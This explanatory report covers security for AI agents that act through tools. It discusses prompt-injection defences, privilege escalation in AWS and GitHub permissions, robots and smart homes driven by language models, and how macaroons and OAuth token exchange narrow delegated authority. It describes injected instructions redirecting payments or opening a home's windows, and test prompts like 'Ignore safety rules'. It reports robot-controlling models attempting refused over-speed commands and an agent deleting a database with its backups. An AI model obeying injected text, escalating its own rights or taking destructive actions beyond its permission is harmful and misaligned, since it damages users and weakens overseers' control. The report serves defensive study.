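| Randori, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |

CaMeL's policy checks stopped the last five successful attacks, out of 622, but also cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. Separating the two models was generally enough to stop the attack without these checks in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, because the attacker needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task.

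These results are weak grounds for leaving the checks off, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and an attacker who knew how CaMeL works might do better. One task asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planning model wrote a program that could call any of the tools, depending on what the file said, which gave control of the agent back to whoever had written the file.

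*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will probably complete more tasks as models get better at planning and writing code. That is plausible for tasks that fail because the model confuses its placeholders or writes a poor program. But a better model can't complete a task that the policy forbids, and Garby and colleagues attribute CaMeL's low score to its strict policies. TypeGuard, another system with similar policies, completed 15 of the 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on.

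### Letting some outside text through

Randori completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, partly because its planning model can make exceptions. If a user asks the agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50, text from the web has to determine where the money goes. The planning model can "endorse" such data, marking it as acceptable for a sensitive action. It writes and tests its program in a simulated world, choosing the endorsements before it reads any real data, so an outsider's text can't influence that choice.

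Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Tracking the data's origin can't distinguish a false request from a genuine one, because both would come from the same untrusted file. Without the endorsement that allowed the payment, Randori blocks the false request, but it would block a genuine one too. CaMeL's developers had encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks their system was meant to stop.

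The tracking can also miss leaks. CaMeL labels a variable as secret when a step that depends on secret data changes it, but a program can also reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. Garby and colleagues give an example in which a program sends an email only if an account balance is above a certain amount, and CaMeL's checks allow it. An attacker would still have to get the planning model to write such a program. FIDES doesn't try to stop this kind of leak. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls may learn a little about the confidential data behind its choices, and Costa and colleagues consider a complete ban on such leaks too restrictive.

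Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons of completed tasks are unfair to these defences, because benchmarks let an ordinary agent act freely, while in practice it often has to ask its user before doing anything consequential. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents finished without any approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action finished 24.3% on its own, and FIDES finished 50.1%. Prudentia, a new version of FIDES that gives the planning model the policies, finished 59.1%.

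Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if an attacker has added an eleventh task and the user doesn't notice it, the agent will carry that out too. The experiments assume that the user always notices such additions.

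## Actuators and the power to change things

An agent can act only through the actuators it has, whether an attacker is steering it or it is making its own mistakes. But "write access" can mean anything from adding a comment to deleting a database.

### Kinds of write action

The table ranks seven kinds of write action, roughly from the narrowest range of possible effects to the widest. The examples come from GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, which lists what people may do in a company's repository under each of five roles. From least to most access, the roles are Read, Triage, Write, Maintain and Admin.

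| Kind of action | What can go wrong | Example on GitHub | Lowest role that allows the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | Someone relies on a false record | Opening an issue | Read |
| Altering | The old content disappears | Editing another person's comment | Write |
| Deleting | Whatever depends on the content stops working | Deleting the repository | Admin |
| Spending | Money leaves and may not come back | Creating a codespace (a rented development computer) for a public repository | Read, at the user's own expense |
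| Communicating outside | Outsiders learn something private | Sending a pull request to a public repository | Read |
| Running code | The code does any of the above | Creating and running a workflow | Write |
| Changing permissions | The agent gains the right to do any of the above | Giving someone access to the repository | Admin |

The ranking is rough, since a large payment can do more harm than deleting a draft. GitHub's roles follow a different order. Deleting a repository requires the highest role, but the lowest role is enough to open a pull request, which is how private data leaked in Invariant Labs' attack.

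Running code and changing permissions rank highest because each can produce all the other effects. An agent that can run code on a computer can use any files, network connections and credentials available on that computer. If the computer stores a token for a payment service, the agent can spend money without a payment tool. An agent that can change permissions can give itself the right to delete a database and then delete it.

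How much an agent can change depends on its environment and permissions. Code that runs in a closed-off environment with no network connection or credentials can change only what is inside that environment. An agent that can only share one folder can't give itself access to a bank account.

A permission change can also outlast the agent's own access. For example, a GitHub deploy key lets a program reach one repository, and GitHub warns that anyone who has the private key can keep using it even after the organisation removes them as a member. An administrator who shuts down an agent therefore also has to look for keys and accounts it created.

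### How AWS and GitHub divide write access

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, labels every operation in its services with an access level. AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* defines five:

- **List:** seeing that something exists, but not its contents.
- **Read:** seeing contents and attributes.
- **Tagging:** changing only the labels attached to a resource.
- **Write:** creating, modifying or deleting resources.
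- **Permissions management:** changing who has access.

The Write level covers adding, altering and deleting. If a summary shows that an agent has "limited" Write access to a storage service, the agent might be able to add files, delete whole storage areas or both. An administrator has to read the full policy to find out which.

AWS advises customers to restrict or regularly monitor policies that include permissions management. This is sensible, but the label doesn't cover every operation that can give an agent more rights. In its list of operations for managing identities, AWS labels the following only as Write:

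- `CreateAccessKey` creates a new key for a specified user. If an agent can do this for an administrator, it can then act with the administrator's rights.
- `AddUserToGroup` gives a user the rights of a group.
- `PassRole` hands a role, which is a set of rights, to an AWS service. The service might be a server that runs the agent's code.

Cloudsplaining is a tool that checks AWS policies. Its documentation page *Privilege Escalation Findings* lists creating another user's access key and passing roles among the ways an attacker can gain further rights. Neither is labelled as permissions management, so an administrator who blocked everything with that label would leave both open. AWS policies can also allow an operation only on resources with a certain tag, so an agent that changes a resource's tag may bring it under a more permissive rule.

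GitHub separates deletion from other changes more clearly than AWS does, but it separates running code less clearly. Its Write role includes creating and running workflows, the scripts that test or release a project, and managing the secrets those scripts use. Giving an agent this role so that it can edit code also lets it run programs.

Applications that connect to GitHub can have narrower access. GitHub has a "Contents" permission for a repository's files and a separate "Workflows" permission for the files that define workflows. An agent with only the Contents permission can't write a new workflow. But if an existing workflow runs the project's tests, the agent can change a test, and the workflow will run the changed version.

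Labels designed for agents have similar gaps. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) labels each tool by where it acts (locally, externally or physically) and by whether it reads, writes or executes. It labels booking a hotel as a local write, the same as changing a calendar entry, though a real booking would usually also spend money and send the guest's details to another company.

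### More tools that act

In November 2024 most of the tools people downloaded for their agents only read or analysed data, but by February 2026 most could change something. Stein (2026) measured this shift in *How are AI agents used?*, using 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools access and read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools directly change something outside the agent. Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

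| Group | Share of all tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Among servers published by registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the growth came from tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer, which can do almost anything a person can do on a screen. The number of servers offering tools that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

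The 65% figure is the share of installed tools that change things, not the share of agents' tool use that does. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and the calculation treats each download as one use of every tool on the server. For example, a browser server with 20 action tools and 5 perception tools counts as 80% action, even if the agent only uses it to read the news. The figures also leave out most servers that run remotely and the ready-made connections in chatbots. Stein cautions that they may mostly show what developers are trying out.

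The figures are better evidence of what agents could do. Most action tools support work with moderate stakes, such as administering computer systems. In higher-stakes occupations, the tools usually handle the lower-stakes tasks. Medical tools, for instance, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. Finance is the main exception, with more tools than expected for such high-stakes work.

### Which actions someone can undo

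Stein suggests that future studies also distinguish actions by how reversible they are. Some powerful actions are easy to undo, while a short email may be impossible to take back.

*POLAR* (2026) explains that researchers in automated planning call an action reversible if further actions can restore the earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensating would be too expensive.

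| Action | What can undo it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a meeting to a calendar | Deleting it | The invitations that guests have already read |
| Altering a file | Restoring an earlier version | Decisions people made from the wrong version |
| Deleting a database | Cancelling a delayed deletion, or restoring a backup | The interruption, and any changes since the backup |
| Paying a supplier | A refund, if the supplier agrees | Fees and delay |
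| Sending a message | Nothing; a correction may help | What the recipient has learned |
| Running code | Rebuilding the computer from a clean copy | Anything the code sent or changed elsewhere |
| Changing permissions | Removing the new right | Everything the agent did with it |

With delayed deletion, a service hides data at once but destroys it only later, as Railway now does, so people have time to notice a mistake. The delay helps only if someone notices in time and the agent can't skip it. An agent that can both delete a file and empty the recycle bin, for example, can skip the delay.

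Staging means the agent prepares a change and something else puts it into effect. A pull request works this way, because the code doesn't change until someone merges it. However, GitHub's Write role also allows merging, so an agent with that role could merge its own change unless the company protects the branch and requires a review. GitHub offers a stricter arrangement for agents that run inside its workflows, where the agent's job can run with only read permissions while a separate job handles the changes it requests.

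A backup can restore deleted data if the agent can't delete the backup too. PocketOS's agent seemed to have deleted both. The backup needs a different credential, stored where the agent can't read it. A backup also restores only what existed when it was made, so a company that backs up every night may lose up to a day's work.

When a change has no earlier copy to restore, a compensating transaction can cancel its effect with a new action. Database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem described this approach in 1987, dividing a long job into steps and giving each step a compensating action. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel for a conference but then can't get a conference ticket. It cancels the hotel and then the flight. The user may still owe a cancellation fee, and the hotel still has the user's details.

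SagaLLM, a 2025 system that *POLAR* describes, applies this to language-model agents. It prepares the compensating actions while planning the job and runs them in reverse order if a step fails. A language model writes the recovery steps, so they can also contain mistakes.

Restoring an agent's software to an earlier point doesn't reverse the agent's effects on the outside world. If the agent made a payment after that point, it will have no record of the payment and may make it again. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) mentions ACRFence, a system that keeps a separate record of irreversible effects to prevent such repeats. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that few systems could undo even internal changes and fewer could undo effects such as payments. Most didn't record which actions had followed from a particular piece of information, so if that information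 turned out to be false, nobody could tell what needed repair.

Software that treats irreversible actions differently has to know which actions those are. MCP lets a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but under the standard, hosts should not trust these marks unless they trust the server, because a malicious server could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. *Can You Undo It?* proposes a shared registry of reversibility classes and treats actions that disclose information separately. *POLAR*'s system instead looks for a sequence of tools that would reverse each call and refuses the call if it is not reversible enough. The tested version did not simulate the full state after the action, so it could miss side effects.

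### Smart homes

Excess access was a problem in smart homes before language models could run them. Fernandes, Jung and Prakash (2016), in *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications*, examined 499 apps for SmartThings, Samsung's home-automation platform. They found that 55% of the apps did not use all the device operations their permissions allowed. The platform had also given 42% of the apps permissions they neither requested nor used.

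Developers often couldn't avoid this, because SmartThings granted access to a whole device at once. An app that only needed to lock a door could also unlock it. Fernandes and colleagues built test attacks that added and stole door codes, switched off a home's vacation mode and set off a false fire alarm.

Most of those apps had a fixed function, so their unused rights mattered mainly if an attacker found a flaw, but an assistant built on a language model can use any of its rights at any time. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed this with Google's Gemini assistants by sending a calendar invitation that contained hidden instructions. The assistant read the invitation when the user asked about upcoming meetings. After an ordinary reply from the user, it opened the home's windows, turned on the boiler or switched on the lights, depending on the version of the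 attack.

Nassi and colleagues rated each attack's effect on the user's daily life as minor, because the user could easily reverse it. But they rated the safety risk from opening the windows as severe, because a burglar could climb in. Closing the windows afterwards would not undo a burglary, so an action that is easy to reverse can still have consequences that are hard to reverse.

Google responded with more confirmation requests for sensitive actions and better detection of injected instructions, among other changes. Nassi and colleagues also recommend a countdown with a cancel button before some actions and a button to reverse an action afterwards, though either button works only if someone is there to press it.

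Home systems can also grade devices by risk. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) ranks questions lowest, followed by lighting and air conditioning, the analysis of camera images, door locks, and finally high-risk alerts. It also describes HearthNet, a system that requires an agent to have a time-limited authorization to operate anything and rejects commands that arrive after the authorization expires. A fixed grading can still be wrong for a particular home, because air conditioning is a comfort for most people but may be essential to someone who is ill during a heatwave.

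### Robots run by language models

Many robots use ROS 2, an open-source framework in which the robot's programs exchange messages. One program might publish the distance to the nearest wall, and another might receive speed commands and turn the wheels. An agent can drive the robot just by sending the right messages.

Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *ROSClaw*, put a checking program between the model and a robot's messages. For a small wheeled robot, they set these limits:

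- The agent can send speed commands, set destinations and read certain sensors.
- The checker refuses speed commands above 1 metre per second or 1.5 radians per second (about 86 degrees).
- The agent can't change the robot's settings or call its other services. Otherwise it might raise the speed limit or send the same command by another route.
- A separate emergency stop halts the robot whatever the agent does.

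The team then gave four models prompts such as "Go as fast as you can" and "Ignore safety rules", and ran 100 trials per model. The table shows the share of trials in which the model tried something the checker refused.

| Model | Trials with a refused command |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% |

None of the refused commands reached the robot. The rates were higher on a four-legged robot and a humanoid, which offered more ways to break the rules. Telling GPT-5.2 the numerical limits lowered its rate from 12% to 9%, and from 22% to 14% in a different framework. So giving the model the limits helped, but the checker enforced them.

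This is good evidence that a simple check can enforce a speed limit on very different models, but it doesn't show that the robot was safe. The checker tests for speed, not collisions, so it would accept a command to drive into a person at 0.9 metres per second. Cardenas and colleagues offer an optional guard that blocks forward movement when an obstacle is within 35 centimetres. When a command specifies a destination, the system relies on the robot's own navigation software to choose a safe path.

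The models took 1.3 to 2.3 seconds on average to choose each step. At maximum speed, the robot could travel more than two metres in that time. A language model can decide where the robot should go, but a faster system has to keep the robot from hitting things on the way.

These limits also assume that the agent can't get around the checker. *OpenRUA* (2026) describes agents that control robots from a command line. Such an agent can use ordinary ROS 2 development tools to list and read the robot's message channels and send commands, without any interface built for agents. An agent that can run code on the robot's network may therefore reach every motor. According to *RIPA* (2026), default ROS 2 settings are unsecured, but authentication and encryption can prevent unauthorised programs from publishing commands.

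Revoking an agent's token may not stop a robot that the agent has already set in motion. In ROS 2, an agent can send a goal, such as a destination, which the robot accepts and then carries out by itself. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) points out that blocking messages after the robot has accepted the goal doesn't cancel it. A monitor has to send a cancellation request with the goal's identifier.

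Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, compared checking commands only before execution with also monitoring them during execution. In 1,000 simulated trials, their system stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Other systems that checked commands beforehand did about as well, but they could not detect problems that developed later. When conditions changed during a task, a robot without monitoring always carried on unsafely, while a robot with monitoring did so in 22.2% of cases. That is a large improvement, but the failure rate would still be far too high for a robot that works near people.

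### Limits that hold for every command

Some limits work without interpreting the agent's command. A power cap, for example, restricts how much energy a device can deliver each second. The cap may be a setting, or it may come from the size of the motor or heating element. A 2-kilowatt heater can't deliver 5 kilowatts, whatever command the agent sends.

An interlock prevents an action unless some condition holds. For example, an electrician can run a saw's power supply through a switch on its safety guard, so that opening the guard cuts the power. The agent can still send a start command, but the motor gets no current.

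Speed and force limits reduce the harm from a collision. A moving robot's energy is

½ × mass × speed²

so a 10-kilogram robot has 5 joules at 1 metre per second and 20 joules at 2 metres per second. Halving the speed removes three quarters of the energy. A force limit matters more when a robot arm presses someone against a wall, since the arm may be moving very slowly.

Other hazards change from moment to moment, so a fixed cap would have to be very strict to prevent them. The Simplex architecture, an older design that Qin and colleagues build on, instead uses a complex controller to do the work and a simple one, thoroughly checked by engineers, that can override it. With an agent, the model could choose the route while the simple controller only measures the distance ahead and brakes.

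The simple controller has to act while it can still prevent the accident. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second. It travels 0.1 metres before it starts to brake and 1²/(2 × 1) = 0.5 metres while braking, so the controller must brake when an obstacle is 0.6 metres away. If the robot waited 2 seconds for a language model to respond, it would need 2.5 metres to stop.

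### How hot an agent can make a room

Suppose an agent controls a 2-kilowatt heater in a room that loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the outside air. If the room is 10 degrees warmer than outside, it loses 1,000 watts and the heater adds 2,000, so the temperature rises. At 20 degrees above the outside temperature, the room loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it:

maximum rise = 2,000 W ÷ 100 W per degree = 20 degrees

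If it is 5 °C outside, the agent can't heat the room above 25 °C. That limit stays the same even if the agent requests 60 °C, leaves the heater on for a month, or an attacker takes full control of it. A forged temperature reading can't change the limit either, because it doesn't depend on a thermometer.

The heater also takes time to reach the limit. If it takes a million joules to warm the room and its contents by one degree, and the room starts at the outside temperature, then after *t* seconds the rise is

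20 × (1 − e^(−t/10,000)) degrees

After 10,000 seconds, or almost three hours, the room is about 12.6 degrees warmer than outside. Someone who checks the room every hour would notice a problem well before the room reached its maximum temperature.

But the heater's power limit caps only the temperature rise. On a 30 °C day, the same heater could bring the room to 50 °C, which is dangerous for anyone who can't leave. A separate cut-out that disconnects the heater at 28 °C would prevent this, though unlike the power limit, it depends on a working temperature sensor.

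The calculation also assumes that the heater is the only heat source and that the rate of heat loss stays the same. The maximum rise would be 40 degrees with a second heater of the same size, or if the agent could halve the heat loss by closing vents. An engineer therefore has to consider together all the devices the agent can reach, much as an analyst does with permissions.

### What physical limits cannot judge

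A cap on the heater does not stop the agent from switching it off, which could let the pipes freeze in winter. It also does not stop the agent from heating an empty room all day, which uses 48 kilowatt-hours. Preventing that requires a limit on total energy use across many actions, because each hour of heating is acceptable on its own.

Limits on speed and force also don't account for what a robot is doing. A gentle movement is harmless with a sponge in the gripper but not with a knife. A robot that moves slowly enough to be safe around people can still put the wrong medicine beside a patient's bed.

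Even stopping isn't always safe. If a robot's gripper opens when it loses power, an emergency stop makes it drop whatever it is carrying. Engineers have to choose a safe state for each device, and sometimes the right choice depends on the situation. A door that unlocks when its controller fails lets people escape from a fire but can also let a burglar in.

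## Passing authority from user to agent to sub-agent

The agent that sends a command to a heater or a database may not be the one the user spoke to. Many agents give parts of a job to other agents, called sub-agents, which often have their own tools and credentials. Each handover is an opportunity to reduce access, but can increase it if done carelessly.

### The subset rule

Attenuation means passing on a right in a narrower form, never a wider one. If everyone in a chain does this, then

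scope of the sub-agent ⊆ scope of the agent ⊆ scope of the user

where ⊆ means "lies within". The sub-agent can then do nothing that the user couldn't do.

The rule fails if each program in the chain uses its own broad credential. Suppose a junior accountant, who is allowed to read invoices but not pay them, asks an assistant to summarise the invoices that arrived by email this month. The assistant finds the emails and asks a finance sub-agent to extract the amounts.

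| | Access the task needs | Access its credential gives |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Reading this month's invoices in the accountant's inbox | Reading and sending all the accountant's email |
| Finance sub-agent | Reading the attachments the assistant passes on | Reading all financial records and paying any supplier |

The assistant has more access than it needs, but no more than the accountant has. The sub-agent can make payments even though the accountant can't, because the company created the sub-agent's account for a different job.

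Surapani and colleagues describe a similar failure. An assistant's task is only to read emails, but one of them contains a stranger's instruction to make a payment. The assistant passes the instruction to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can identify the program that called it but can't trace the request back to the stranger's email.

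The assistant could tell the sub-agent to read and do nothing else, but models don't always follow instructions, and agents often give their sub-agents only a partial description of the task. It is safer to give the sub-agent only the overlap between the assistant's scope and the rights of its own role:

scope of the sub-agent = scope of the assistant ∩ rights of the sub-agent's role

The finance role includes payments but the assistant's scope doesn't, so the overlap leaves them out.

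Something then has to enforce the narrower scope. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes three ways to give another program limited access to a service. A credential holder can forward the program's requests through a go-between, ask for a new credential with fewer rights, or derive a narrower credential from its own. The paper introduces the macaroon, a token from which any holder can derive a narrower one without contacting the service.

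### How macaroons work

A macaroon is a bearer token with a public identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The service that issues it keeps a secret root key for that identifier.

The signature comes from a keyed hash, a function H that combines a secret key with a message and produces a short string. Only someone with the key can calculate the string for a given message, and the string doesn't reveal the key.

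The service calculates the first signature from the root key K and the identifier. Whoever adds a caveat uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

s₀ = H(K, identifier)

s₁ = H(s₀, first caveat)

s₂ = H(s₁, second caveat)

Each new signature replaces the old one in the token.

Birgisson and colleagues use the example of a service that stores data in numbered chunks. Suppose a user has the original token and narrows it for an agent, which narrows it again for a sub-agent. The table shows only the beginning and end of each signature.

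| Holder | Caveats | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| User | None | s₀ = 90…fc |
| Agent | Chunks 100 to 500 | s₁ = f5…30 |
| Sub-agent | Chunks 100 to 500; reading only | s₂ = 0a…9f |

When the sub-agent asks to read chunk 235, the service makes these checks:

1. It uses the identifier to find the root key.
2. It calculates s₀, s₁ and s₂ again from the root key, the identifier and the two caveats.
3. It compares the result with the signature in the token.
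4. It checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

The sub-agent can't remove the "reading only" caveat. If it deletes those words, the service will calculate s₁, which doesn't match the s₂ in the token. To make the altered token valid, the sub-agent would need s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. It could add a caveat for "chunks 100 to 900", but it would gain no extra access, because a request has to satisfy all the caveats.

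This guarantees that a derived token never grants more authority than the one before, but not that anyone will narrow it. A careless or hijacked agent can give its own token to the sub-agent, or the sub-agent may find that token if both run on the same computer. Someone who steals a macaroon can also use it within the limits set by its caveats, although a caveat can restrict its use to a particular network address.

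The service must also be able to check each caveat, so a caveat has to state a limit like "chunks 100 to 500" rather than "only what the summary needs".

### Conditions that another service checks

Some conditions concern facts that the storage service doesn't know, such as whether a manager has approved the work. A macaroon can require proof from a separate approval service:

1. The agent's software creates a fresh key and adds a caveat with two encrypted copies of it. One copy, together with the condition, is for the approval service. The software encrypts the other with the token's current signature, so that the storage service can read it.
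2. The sub-agent sends the approval service its copy.
3. If the condition holds, the approval service uses the fresh key to sign a second macaroon, which may be valid for only a few seconds.
4. The sub-agent sends both macaroons to the storage service, which recovers the fresh key from its own copy and uses it to check the approval.

The storage service doesn't need a direct relationship with the approval service, so a company could add its own approval step to a storage provider's tokens, as long as the provider accepts macaroons.

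Few services support macaroons. In a presentation on them, Madden (2024) gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them, though software can treat ordinary OAuth fields, such as the scope and expiry time, as caveats. Only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because checking requires the root key and anyone with that key can forge tokens, so an agent that uses ten independent services would need ten macaroons. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that avoids this problem.

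### Token exchange

OAuth token exchange leaves the narrowing to the authorization server. Under the standard, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a sub-agent can send the server one token that represents the user and another that represents itself. It also names the service it wants to use and the scope it wants. If the server agrees, it issues a new token, which might contain the following for the accountant's task:

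| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject | The accountant |
| Current actor | The finance sub-agent |
| Earlier actor | The assistant |
| Audience | The invoice archive |
| Scope | `invoices:read` |
| Expiry | 60 seconds after issue |

The archive can now record that the sub-agent read an invoice on the accountant's behalf. Jones and colleagues call this delegation. The server can instead issue a token that names only the accountant, which they call impersonation. The archive then can't tell the sub-agent from the accountant.

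Under the standard, the list of earlier actors is only a record, and a service must not use it to decide whether to allow a request. If the company discovers that the assistant was hijacked, the archive has no approved way to refuse every token that passed through the assistant. The authorization server has to stop issuing such tokens, and it can also use a field in the user's token that names who may act for the user.

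The standard does not require the new token to have a narrower scope than the old one. Jones and colleagues recommend limited scopes and short lifetimes, but the server issues tokens according to its own policy. *Bounded Agents* makes the same criticism: a record of who delegated to whom does not reduce anyone's access. A badly configured server can even increase access. If it doesn't check who is asking, a thief can exchange one stolen token for others.

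Token exchange gives a company more oversight than macaroons do, because the server can refuse a handover and can identify who took part in it. A macaroon's caveats show its limits but not who added them. However, token exchange requires a request to the server for every handover, which may be inconvenient for an agent that creates many sub-agents for a few seconds each.

Different companies' systems may also record the same chain differently. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for extending, disclosing or checking a chain over several exchanges. Their draft proposes six formats, with options to reveal all or only part of the chain. A second draft, McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026), proposes a consistent way to represent actors across several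 kinds of token.

All these proposals start from a scope that someone has already chosen. The "authenticated delegation" that South and colleagues proposed in 2025 extends OAuth for agents too, but it also covers how to choose the scope. As Surapani and colleagues describe it, software should translate a user's permissions from ordinary language into access rules that a person can review. In the accountant's case, "summarise this month's invoices" might become a rule that allows reading 12 particular attachments. The reviewer then has a chance to catch a bad translation, if the rules are short and clear enough to read.

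### A test of narrowing at every step

*Bounded Agents*, a paper from August 2026, moves the narrowing to a gateway that all tool calls pass through. For each agent, the gateway keeps a list of permitted resources, kinds of action and classes of data, and a list of forbidden combinations of actions. At each handover it applies two rules:

permitted to the sub-agent = permitted to the agent ∩ permitted to the sub-agent's role

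forbidden to the sub-agent = forbidden to the agent ∪ forbidden to the sub-agent's role

The gateway checks each action against the history of the whole session, as in Parkinson and colleagues' proposal. That history covers every agent in the chain, so an agent and its sub-agent can't split a forbidden combination of actions between them.

The paper proves that the resources an agent can reach never increase from one step of the chain to the next. They may stay the same, because the proof doesn't require a company to choose narrower roles.

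In tests of 99 delegation chains with two to eight steps, the gateway correctly allowed 23 requests and correctly refused the other 76. The refused requests included attempts to widen a scope, use an expired grant and split a forbidden combination between agents. These results show that the software follows its own rules, but they are weaker evidence that the rules suit real companies, because the paper's author designed the tests.

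The paper also used three public collections of attacks: InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench and AgentDojo. The tests measured the gateway separately from the model's own resistance by assuming that the model would attempt the attack. On AgentDojo, for example, the test software inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

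| Collection | Kind of attack | Without the gateway | With the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Doing direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | Stealthy attacks | 100% | 30.0% |
| Agent Security Bench | Disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Sending data out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Deleting or removing something | 38.6% | 4.0% |
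| AgentDojo | Making other unwanted changes | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The gateway is effective against data theft because theft usually takes two steps, reading and sending, and the gateway can forbid that pair. This protection requires a complete list of forbidden pairs. When the test left one pair off the list, 39.9% of InjecAgent's data-theft attempts succeeded.

Direct harm often takes only one permitted action, so a rule that forbids pairs of actions doesn't prevent it. The gateway also sorts actions into broad kinds. Of the 18 AgentDojo attacks that got past it, 12 created a false calendar event during a task that also involved writing, and the gateway treated both as permitted writes. The stealthy attacks that succeeded on Agent Security Bench used tools that send data out but were wrongly labelled as writes in the test. The gateway blocks these attacks when the tools are labelled correctly.

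An attacker can also read data in one session and send it in another, because the history resets with each session. *Bounded Agents* confirms that this attack works and leaves it for future research.

The protection made agents less useful. Across 949 combinations of a task and an attack, the share of users' tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved risky actions, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused those actions outright. In the banking tasks, outright refusal reduced completion from 68.8% to 50.0%, which is probably too large a drop for an assistant people are supposed to rely on.

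### Taking authority back

A user may want to stop an agent partway through a job. This is simple with the caretaker that Miller and Shapiro describe, a program that forwards messages until someone switches it off. Alice's code creates the caretaker and a second small program, the revoker, which share a variable that refers to Carol. Alice gives Bob the caretaker and keeps the revoker. When she runs the revoker, it empties the variable, and the caretaker can no longer forward Bob's messages to Carol. If Bob has shared the caretaker with a sub-agent, the sub-agent loses access at the same moment.

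A proxy can do the same for an agent if it keeps the real token to itself and the agent has no other route to the service. Miller and Shapiro warn that their simple version fails if Carol gives Bob direct access in a reply. A service that returned a new token to the agent would create the same problem.

Without a go-between, it may take longer to end an agent's access. Suppose a sub-agent exchanges the assistant's token at 10:20 for its own, which is valid for an hour. At 10:25 the user notices a problem and revokes the assistant's token. Under the exchange standard, this doesn't necessarily affect the sub-agent's token, because the exchange creates no lasting link between the two. If the service checks only signatures and expiry times, the sub-agent can continue until 11:20 and send 3,300 more requests at one a second.

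A 60-second token would reduce this to at most 60 requests. But the sub-agent has to keep renewing it, and the authorization server has to check each time whether the user has withdrawn the original grant. If the server renews the token without this check, the short lifetime achieves little. If the server is down for a few minutes, every agent that depends on it stops.

With macaroons, the service can revoke a grant by deleting the root key, which disables the original token and every token derived from it. This works even if the user doesn't know which sub-agents exist, but it also stops the ones that were behaving well. A more selective method uses a caveat that requires recent proof from a revocation service that the grant is still valid. The revocation service stops issuing proofs once the user withdraws the grant.

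| Method | Longest delay before new requests fail | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off a go-between | Almost none | Every request has to pass through it |
| Letting a token expire | The rest of the token's lifetime | Short lifetimes require frequent renewal |
| Checking a revocation list | The time the list takes to update | The service has to consult the list for each request |
| Requiring recent proof | The rest of the proof's lifetime | Agents stop if the revocation service is unavailable |

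An agent can do damage before even a short-lived token expires. PocketOS's agent deleted a database in nine seconds, so a 60-second token with the same rights would not have prevented the deletion. Short lifetimes help more against a stolen token or a problem that develops slowly.

Somebody also has to decide to revoke access. Surapani and colleagues list events that should trigger revocation, such as the end of a task, a leaked credential or a sign of prompt injection. The end of the task is easy to miss because nothing has gone wrong, and a token may remain valid for hours after the agent has finished.

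### A narrow token used for the wrong purpose

Attenuation limits which actions an agent can take, but it can't ensure that the agent takes the ones the user wanted. Suppose a user asks an agent to correct the spelling in a contract and gives it a token that lets it edit only that document for ten minutes. If the agent deletes a clause within those ten minutes, the token still permits the edit.

A narrower token could protect the clause by permitting only changes to individual words, but the agent could still add "not" after "shall" or replace one name with another. To exclude every harmful edit, the token would have to list the correct edits, and writing that list would require doing the agent's job.

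### Amazon v. Perplexity

The subset rule also means that users can't give an agent rights they don't have. Inside a company, an administrator can usually look up those rights, but on another company's website, it may be unclear whether a customer has the right to let an agent use their account.

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are disputing this in court. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025 under a federal and a Californian law against unauthorised computer access. The Indian Express reports in *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* that Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly entering private customer accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop. Perplexity replied that users may choose any AI they want, and that Amazon objects because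 agents don't look at its advertisements.

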